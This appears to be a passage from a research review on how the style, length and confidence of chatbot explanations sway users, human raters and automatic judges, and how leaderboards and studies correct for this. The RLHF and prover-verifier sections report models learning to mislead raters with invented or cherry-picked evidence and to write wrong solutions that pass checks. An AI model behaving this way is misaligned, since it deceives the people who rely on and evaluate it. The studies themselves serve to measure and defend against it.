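Nine of the 16 participants also believed that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least partly, how it reached its answers. Four of them got this impression from the step-by-step format. Several participants who knew more about language models disagreed, and one pointed out that ChatGPT explains how a normal person would reach the answer.

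Longer explanations may also be more persuasive. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations. In the exam experiment, people accepted 64.5% of answers with the full trace and 58.5% with the shorter summary. But a summary differs from a trace in more than length, and the difference in acceptance was small for groups of this size. A better test would add words without adding evidence and see whether people accept more wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite a related 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people who read a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy.

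### Errors planted in the reasoning

Readers may accept a wrong answer because they don't notice a flaw in the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw one image and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step explanation of whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers checked that the original explanations were free of errors, then planted an error in some of them by leaving out a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail.

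Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They gave the last two answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Planted error | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
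| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were much worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented details. Some of those who reported an error in an incomplete explanation were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported one when there was none. A reader can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there, because, unlike the other two errors, it leaves nothing on the page to object to. Park and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.

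Unnoticed omissions are a particular concern for simplified explanations, because the medical summaries in the previous section sometimes left out a comparison group, a dose or the need for regular checks. If people are as poor at noticing omissions in medical texts as in the moral scenarios, they will often trust a simplified answer as much as a complete one. The results from the moral scenarios can't confirm this, but they are a reason to test it.

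People who missed a planted error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as people who had read an explanation with no error. Those who spotted the error gave much lower ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. Spotting the error could have lowered their ratings, but people who already disagreed with the verdict also had more reason to look for a flaw in the argument. Moral questions may encourage this, since people often already have opinions about them.

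The participants also had an advantage over ordinary readers because the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Someone skimming a chatbot's reply isn't prompted to look for errors and may well miss more of them.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "possibly", and confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "without doubt". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

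These averages appear to include the explanations with no planted error, so some of the decrease may come from fewer false alarms. The paper reports that the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that a confident tone also hid real mistakes. But the tone didn't make people agree with the verdict more. Average agreement was 3.78 for confident explanations and 3.85 for neutral ones, and average trust was 2.70 for both.

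A confident tone made people less likely to report problems but did not make the conclusion more persuasive. This is a reason for users to be wary of prompts such as "explain this clearly and confidently", which could remove the words that lead them to look more closely.

### Whether simple wording is more persuasive

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency." People tend to judge statements as more likely to be true when they are easy to read or understand. If this applies to chatbot replies, a wrong answer in plain language could be more convincing than the same answer in technical language. Kim and colleagues argue that people without the time or expertise to assess an explanation will rely on superficial cues such as fluency.

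However, text that is too simple for its reader can be less persuasive. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people who held a financial misconception discuss it with a chatbot that tried to correct it. One experiment compared arguments matched to each participant's self-rated financial sophistication with arguments at least three levels above or below it. Participants rated their belief in the misconception before and after the discussion on a scale from −100 to 100.

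Arguments matched to the participant's level reduced belief by an average of 54.39 points. Arguments below their level reduced it by about 26 points, which was 28.65 points less than matched ones. Arguments above their level reduced it by 12.53 points more than matched ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. People who received arguments below their level also found them less convincing and considered the AI less competent.

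This is evidence that simpler arguments aren't always more persuasive, but it doesn't refute the research on fluency. A simpler financial argument may contain less information as well as easier words, so people may have rejected it because it was weaker. Readers can also find a text easy to understand but patronizing. The participants who received arguments three levels below their own can't have been complete beginners, the people most likely to ask for a plain-language explanation.

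In another experiment, people with below-average financial sophistication changed their beliefs more than others, and they generally rated the chatbot as more credible. They may have been easier to persuade because they knew less about the subject, regardless of the chatbot's wording.

In all of these conversations, the chatbot was supposed to correct a false belief, so the results don't show how simple wording affects whether people accept wrong answers. To test that directly, researchers would write plain and technical versions of the same wrong answers, with the same evidence, and compare how often beginners and experts accept each version. Kim and colleagues list simplicity and jargon among the features of explanations that their experiment didn't study.

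### Conversations that reinforce a mistake

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief even when it isn't told to defend it. Ross and colleagues compared their corrective chatbot with one told only to discuss the misconception. The second chatbot didn't change people's beliefs on average, but 27.6% of the people who talked to it came to believe the misconception at least five points more strongly, compared with 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task. The effect was about half as large among people who wrote out their own reasons for the belief without a chatbot.

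This may be because the model didn't consistently identify the misconceptions as false. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with several of them, it agreed on some attempts and disagreed on others. A user who asks such a model to explain a false belief could therefore get an explanation that supports the belief.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a chatbot that keeps giving them bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

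When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive, which means people couldn't tell from the conversations alone which assistant to trust.

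People trusted the AI assistants highly at first, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In an experiment comparing AI and human advisers, people relied on the AI 83% of the time and on other participants 65% of the time.

Conversation was also much more persuasive than a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A". This fits the finding that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer, although a conversation also lets the assistant respond to objections and flatter the user. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Arguing for the truth gave the assistants a small advantage, and only when people were already confident in their first answer.

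These assistants were told to argue for a particular answer, so the experiments don't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. They do suggest that someone may use a chatbot for months without learning how reliable it is. A programmer soon finds out whether code works by running it, but someone who asks about a historical event may never discover that the answer was wrong.

### When readers can check the steps

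An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than finding the answer. In the orange-drink problem, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16 liters, but its explanation reached the correct total of 15, then 14, before returning to 16. A reader who can follow the arithmetic has a good chance of noticing that these totals conflict, while the answer alone would give them no steps to check.

Checking may also require a fact from outside the explanation. One question in the ChatGPT study was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, an error that checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal. One participant accepted the answer at first, then opened a source, saw the mistake and worked out the correct answer.

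Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they could solve each exam problem, which gives a rough test of whether knowledge makes explanations more useful. The table shows how often participants at each level of self-rated ability judged an answer correctly.

| What participants saw | Already knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
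| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did no better with an explanation, presumably because they could compare the model's answer with their own. A one-sided argument produced a 13.6-point gain for people who might have solved the problem with more time, but only a 4.5-point gain for those who couldn't solve it. This is consistent with people needing some knowledge to check an argument.

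However, the results for summaries were the opposite, and traces helped both groups about equally. Splitting 25 people into three categories leaves few judgements in each, so the pattern is only suggestive.

An explanation can also be easy to check and still mislead people who don't check it. The two population figures in Theta's reply were enough to show that its claim about Brazil was wrong, yet people accepted most of the answers that contained contradictions of this kind. Asking for a simpler explanation could have made the mistake harder to find. "Yes, most South Americans live in Brazil" is easier to read, but it leaves out both population figures.

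## How raters and automatic judges are swayed by style, and how scores are corrected

Developers rank chatbots, and partly train them, using judgements of which of two replies is better. Collecting these judgements from people is slow and expensive, so developers often use an automatic judge instead. If long or confident replies win more often than their content deserves, the bias distorts the ranking and can carry over into the next model. Asking for steps or brevity changes a reply's length and layout, so it can change the score even when the answer is equally correct.

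### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The research group LMSYS launched the site, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A model with a lead of 0.4 in strength wins about 60% of votes, and one with a lead of 1 wins about 73%. Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect the predicted win rates, so the site fixes one model's score and sets the others relative to it. For example, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) fixes Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1,114.

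Arena also publishes the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores, and counts two models as tied if these ranges overlap. More votes narrow the ranges, but they don't remove a bias that most voters share.

### What human raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. The researchers used hidden system prompts to make five models answer authoritatively, cautiously, in technical language, or in short words "as if you were talking to a child". Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 replies, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

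The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive replies and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious replies, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers found that complex replies were less likely to contain factual errors than simple ones. The crowdworkers apparently didn't notice this difference, since the number of errors they counted didn't vary significantly with complexity. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks only estimate the true error rate.

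Other crowdworkers rated the replies for overall quality. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a reply sounded, although good replies may simply sound more assertive. In a related experiment, a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did.

Hosking's raters may have failed to notice the errors, but people can also prefer an answer they know is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 71 people compared pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events that the model couldn't know about. One reply admitted this and the other made something up. The instructions said that one of the replies was false, yet people preferred the false one in 69.6% of 355 choices. One table in the paper swaps these counts, but this is probably a labelling error, because a second experiment gave nearly the same result.

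In that second experiment, participants also had to say whether a sentence from their chosen reply was true. They still preferred the invented answer 68.25% of the time, and 85% of those who chose it judged the sentence correctly, so most seem to have known the answer was invented. But participants had no stake in the answers, and when asked directly, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence, so the preference may not hold when someone needs the information.

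Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had people and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got higher ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. All three experiments used models that are now obsolete, but people's rating habits may have changed less than the models have.

### What automatic judges reward

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five automatic judges on pairs of replies that deserved a tie. In some pairs, the content was the same but one reply used markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. In others, one reply was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer reply minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge scores zero.

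| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. The judges could have been right to prefer markdown if it made the replies easier to read, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong preference for it chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The length scores come from only 50 pairs, so Claude's small preference for shorter replies may be due to chance. When Soumik cut replies off partway through, all five judges usually preferred the full version.

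People also favor long replies, but perhaps less than automatic judges do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of speech models, puts the preference for longer answers at 17.3% for automatic judges and 12.9% for people. The preference isn't universal. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), length correlated with the judge's scores at 0.15 at most. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of two smaller models but didn't score higher for it.

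A judge's bias can stay hidden if the biased choice is usually right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes judges that favor the more informative of two answers about an image, even when it is wrong. On the original test, where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the first test and 50% on the second.

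Text that looks like reasoning can also sway a judge. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists the chain-of-thought format among the features that can affect scores regardless of content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which phrases that only announce reasoning could earn a passing mark without any solution. If adding "think step by step" to a prompt raises the score, part of the gain may therefore come from how the reply looks, unless the judge reliably checks the answer.

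Soumik also tried asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 points but produced no significant gain for the other four. Adding a scoring rubric and judging each pair in both orders raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The best combination agreed with people only 71% of the time. Agreement is an imperfect goal, because a judge can improve its score by sharing people's biases.

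### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's reply with one from a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's reply is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a prompt could change a model's win rate. They told models either to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates before and after they corrected for length.

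| Model and version of the score | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, original | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's replies were as long as the baseline's. It starts from a formula for the judge's verdicts:

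P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ × d)

Here σ(t) is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, ΔL is how much longer the model's reply is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less when a reply is already much longer. The last term accounts for the difficulty d of each instruction, where ψ is how much that difficulty affects the model's chances.

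Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard. For each model, they then find the values of θ, φ and ψ that best reproduce the judge's verdicts. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each of the 805 instructions and take the average. The method needs no new replies, but it therefore doesn't show what would happen if the model actually wrote at the length the correction assumes.

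The correction almost eliminated the effect of the prompts on Mixtral's score. For Claude 2.1, it only reduced the gap between concise and detailed replies from 15.2 to 12.1 points. The remaining gap could be bias that the correction missed, or the detailed replies could have been better. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar problem with another model, whose corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length.

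Developers could also try to exploit the correction by cutting short the replies on which their model did badly, so that length seemed to explain the losses. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's replies, its win rate was 3.7% on the original measure but 25.9% on the corrected one. They then added a penalty that limits how much the formula can attribute to length, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

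The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the automatic judge had given length more weight than human voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is closer to the truth, because those voters have style preferences too.

### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for human votes. It adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry model:

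P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × z)

Here z measures the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. A program estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes. For length, z starts as the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both replies. This gives a third for replies of 20 and 40 tokens, but only about 2% for replies of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales the values so that the effects of different style features are comparable.

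Suppose people cast 1,000 votes between models A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, let z be 1 when A's reply is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| A's reply | Votes | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than B's | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Shorter than B's | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All replies | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

Without the style term, A's lead is the natural logarithm of 560/440, or 0.24, which corresponds to its 56% win rate. With the term, the two strengths and γ must fit the first two rows. A 60% win rate requires β_A − β_B + γ = 0.405, and a 40% win rate requires β_A − β_B − γ = −0.405, so γ = 0.405 and β_A − β_B = 0. A's lead disappears because the longer reply won 60% of the time whichever model wrote it, and A wrote the longer reply more often.

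Of the four style features LMSYS included, length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a reply that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the votes against an equally strong opponent. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because replies with lists also tend to be long.

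Controlling for all four features lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMArena later found that the effects of style on votes stayed fairly stable up to July 2025, so they weren't limited to the 2024 models.

Arena has kept finding new influences to correct for. In April 2025, it tested terms for emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each reply from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones, and neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two more terms in May 2026, when it began counting votes from a new kind of session. Voters in these sessions favored the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the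 earlier turns.

### What the corrections leave in

Style control can't separate the effect of a reply's length from the effect of what the extra words said. In the example with 1,000 votes, the longer replies might have won because they included a warning or the working for a calculation. The votes would be the same, so style control would still remove A's lead, even though A had earned it.

Correcting for length is particularly difficult with step-by-step prompts, because written steps make a reply longer and can also make it more accurate, so the correction could remove part of a real improvement. LMSYS gives chain of thought as an example of a factor that can increase both length and quality, and says randomized experiments are needed to separate the two.

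Conversely, the correction doesn't penalize a short, plain answer for being false, because none of the four style features measures whether an answer is true. In the earlier example of the withdrawn drug, the reply "Twice a day" has no headings, lists or unnecessary words. If it beats a longer reply that explains the withdrawal, style control will make the win count for more, because the model won despite being brief.

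The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default on its leaderboard for search tools, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chats. Since June 2026, it has also used signals such as file downloads, retries and user disapproval to rank models that carry out tasks. These signals are better evidence than votes of whether people could use the result, but, like votes, they may not be affected by an error that nobody notices.

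*Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between judges' preferences and results on more concrete tests of what alignment training is meant to improve. A model can therefore rise in a judge's ranking without improving on those tests.

### Training for approval

Developers also train chatbots on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that this model rates highly. If raters miss certain mistakes, the chatbot can earn high ratings with replies that contain them instead of correct answers.

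Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After RLHF, people approved of more outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

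The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people tried. The time limit probably made the problem worse, since people would have caught more mistakes with more time. But paid raters also work under time pressure, and the experiment shows that higher approval doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

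In April 2025, Arena said that a version of Meta's Llama 4 on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. It added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and changed its policies. When Arena controlled for style, tone and emojis, the customized model fell in the ranking. This shows that the model's style had helped it win votes, but not that its answers were less accurate than those of its rivals.

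### Training for solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train models to write solutions that are easier to check, using grade-school math problems with known answers. They first found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder for people to assess.

Their alternative trains a large model, the prover, alongside a smaller one, the verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. In some rounds the prover is "helpful" and is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In others it is "sneaky" and is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the cycle. The verifier gradually becomes harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that show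 clearly why they are right.

The benefit carried over to people working under a time limit, who became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training progressed. They also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training produced a model that was better at deceiving them.

Training the helpful prover to write clearer solutions improved its accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax". The lost accuracy may be acceptable when someone has to check each solution before using it, but not when a program can check the answer automatically. The method also needs training problems with known answers, which are much easier to find in school mathematics than in medicine or history.

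## How to test whether a prompt changes correctness

To test whether a prompt makes a model's answers more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers, or a way to check each statement in a reply. The preferences of raters and automatic judges can't show this, because both respond to style. Researchers also need to try every prompt on the same questions. Otherwise, a difference of a few points could just mean that one set of questions was harder.

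### One experiment with four prompts

Suppose researchers want to know how step-by-step and plain-language requests affect one model's accuracy. They collect 200 questions with known answers, including calculations, factual questions and questions with a false premise. They then ask the model each question with four different prompts.

| Prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Direct | "Give only the answer." |
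| Stepwise | "Think step by step, then give the answer." |
| Plain | "Explain the answer in everyday words." |
| Solve, then simplify | The stepwise prompt, then a second message: "Now explain that in everyday words." |

The researchers keep the model, its settings and the system prompt the same, and start a new chat for each question. Every prompt asks for the final answer in the same marked place, which helps prevent errors in extracting it. For the fourth prompt, the researchers can reuse the stepwise replies they already have and send the second message after them. Any difference between those replies and the simplified versions then comes from the second message.

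Researchers who want to advise ordinary users should also test the question with no added instruction, since most people never ask a model for only the answer.

A token limit can make one prompt score higher than another even if it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. *RCCM* (2026) compares a request for concise reasoning with a control that reserves 128 tokens for the answer. When a Phi model could generate only 2,048 tokens in total, reserving tokens for the answer improved its score, and the result was not significantly different from that of concise reasoning. At 4,096 tokens, reserving them made no significant difference. Under a tight limit, a request for concise reasoning may help mainly by letting the model reach its answer before it runs out of tokens.

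A program can check a numerical answer against the answer key, but people have to grade longer replies. These graders should see the replies in random order, without the prompts. They can often still recognize a reply written for a lay reader and infer which prompt produced it, so where possible they should see only the final answer or a list of the reply's claims.

### Thirty questions gained and eighteen lost

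Suppose the direct and stepwise prompts give these results:

| | Right with steps | Wrong with steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when direct** | 102 | 18 |
| **Wrong when direct** | 30 | 50 |

The model gets 120 questions right with the direct prompt and 132 with the stepwise one, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 48 questions where the two prompts led to different verdicts. If the prompts were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to go one way as the other. With b questions gained and c lost, the statistic is:

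(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.08, so two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. An exact calculation, which treats the 48 questions as coin tosses, gives about 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 13 points. The stepwise prompt looks promising, but the experiment hasn't shown that it is better. If the true gain is 6 points and questions switch at the same rate, the researchers would need about 520 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

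Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the researchers had treated 60% and 66% as results from two separate sets of 200 questions, the p-value would have been about 0.21, because that calculation allows for differences in difficulty between the sets, which can't exist when both prompts are tested on the same questions. Comparing three prompts with the direct one also creates three opportunities for a false positive, so a cautious significance threshold would be 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017.

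The average doesn't show that 18 questions went from right to wrong, which is 15% of those the model answered correctly with the direct prompt. A user who mostly asks questions like these would get worse answers by following advice that improves the average. The new errors may also matter more than the gains. For example, one wrong drug dose outweighs 30 extra correct trivia answers.

The researchers should therefore read the 18 questions. If 14 of them ask the model to spot a pattern in examples, and most of the 30 gains are calculations, the best advice may be to request steps only for calculations. They should test that advice on new questions, because a difference found by searching through 48 questions may be due to chance.

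### Telling real losses from random ones

Some of the 18 losses may be due to the random choice of tokens. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, whichever prompt it gets. If the researchers ask each question once per prompt, about ten answers will change from wrong to right and about ten from right to wrong, even though the prompts are equally good.

Sampling ten replies to each question under each prompt, or 8,000 replies in all, helps separate real changes in correctness from random variation. A question that drops from nine correct replies out of ten to two probably reflects a real loss, while a drop from six to five means little. Running the direct prompt twice also shows how many answers switch between correct and incorrect when the prompt stays the same.

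Replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so ten replies to each of 200 questions are not 2,000 independent tests. Researchers should calculate the share of correct replies to each question under each prompt, then compare the 200 pairs of shares. Treating every reply as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Checking an explanation claim by claim

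An explanation can contain both true and false statements, so a single verdict of right or wrong loses information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that their source supported with claims that it didn't. They therefore split each text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every statement against a chosen source. If S is the number of supported claims in a reply and N the number of unsupported ones, its precision is:

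P = S / (S + N)

A model's FActScore is the average share of facts in its replies that a reference source supports, excluding replies in which it declined to answer. Min and colleagues checked model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, though that figure is now only of historical interest. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version.

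The method assumes that the source is enough to determine whether each claim is supported, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption fits medical advice poorly, because a wrong dose would count the same as a wrong approval date. Splitting an answer into claims can also hide overgeneralization if a claim loses a condition such as "in most adults", so each claim has to keep its conditions.

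Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its precision by saying less. In the biographies they tested, claims near the end were markedly less accurate than those near the beginning, so a model could score higher by stopping early. It could also score higher by declining to answer questions about obscure people, because the average excludes refusals.

SAFE, a later automatic checker that looks claims up with Google Search, adds a measure of how much a reply contains. Nobody can list every fact that a good open-ended answer might include, so SAFE sets a target of K supported claims. *VERISCORE* (2024) uses the same formula:

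R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Here R is recall, the share of the target that the reply reaches. The table compares two imaginary leaflets with K set to 20.

| Leaflet | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 18 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Short | 3 | 0 | 100% | 15% | 0.26 |

The short leaflet scores higher on precision, but the long one scores higher on F1@20. With K set to 3, both would reach full recall and the short one would have the higher F1, 1.00 to 0.95. Researchers therefore have to choose K before they see the results. The choice of K also affects real scores. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored highest on one test at both settings, but its score fell from 95.0 with K at 64 to 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64.

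Recall of this kind counts any supported claim, whether or not the reader needs it. A leaflet could reach its target with facts about a drug's history and still omit the warning about kidney disease. When researchers know what a text must contain, they can list the required points in advance and calculate coverage directly:

coverage = required points stated correctly / all required points

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) takes this approach for tasks where the prompt supplies all the claims, setting K to the number of claims. Researchers should report precision and coverage separately for the plain prompt in the four-prompt experiment, because simplifying can add false claims as well as remove needed ones.

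### When length changes the score

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested how much answer length affects precision, the share of an answer's claims that the source documents support. The models answered from documents found by a search program, and an automatic judge measured precision. For 50 questions, the researchers kept the model and documents the same and varied only the instruction about length.

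| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Share of claims supported | Share after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No length instruction | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| In detail | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The concise answers scored 0.179 higher than the detailed ones before the adjustment and 0.110 lower after it. Levy and colleagues conclude that the concise answers had seemed better because they made fewer claims, which gave the judge fewer chances to find an unsupported one.

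However, making fewer claims doesn't by itself raise a percentage. If every claim had an 80% chance of being supported, short and long answers would both average 80%. Short answers score higher only if the claims they leave out are less likely to be supported than the ones they keep, which fits the finding that biographies became less accurate towards the end. Longer answers clearly scored lower only among the detailed ones. Among the concise answers and those without a length instruction, length had almost no relationship with the score.

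The adjusted figures need caution because the instruction determined how long the answers were. Detailed answers were about six times as long as concise ones, so the adjustment has to estimate how each kind would have scored at lengths it seldom had. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) calls its length adjustment merely descriptive for the same reason.

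Another comparison by Levy and colleagues had the opposite result. A prompt that told the model to cite a passage for each claim produced longer answers but scored 0.774, compared with 0.613 for a one-sentence prompt. The content of the extra words evidently matters, as well as their number. All these scores measure agreement with the documents, which may be wrong.

Answer length can also predict errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares methods for detecting wrong answers without knowing the right ones. The table gives each method's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones. A score of 0.5 is equal to guessing.

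| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies across replies) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states vary across replies) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten replies | 0.721 | 0.713 |

For Mistral, average length identified wrong answers better than every detector in the study except semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer, possibly because the model elaborated on its first mistake. The experiment used two small models and short factual questions, so it doesn't show that a long explanation is probably false.

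The same paper shows how a poor scoring method can mark answers wrong because they are long. Many researchers had labelled answers right or wrong by their word overlap with a reference answer. Replies of more than 100 tokens always failed this check, whether or not they were correct. Repeating sentences in Mistral's replies raised the detection score on one test from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no information.

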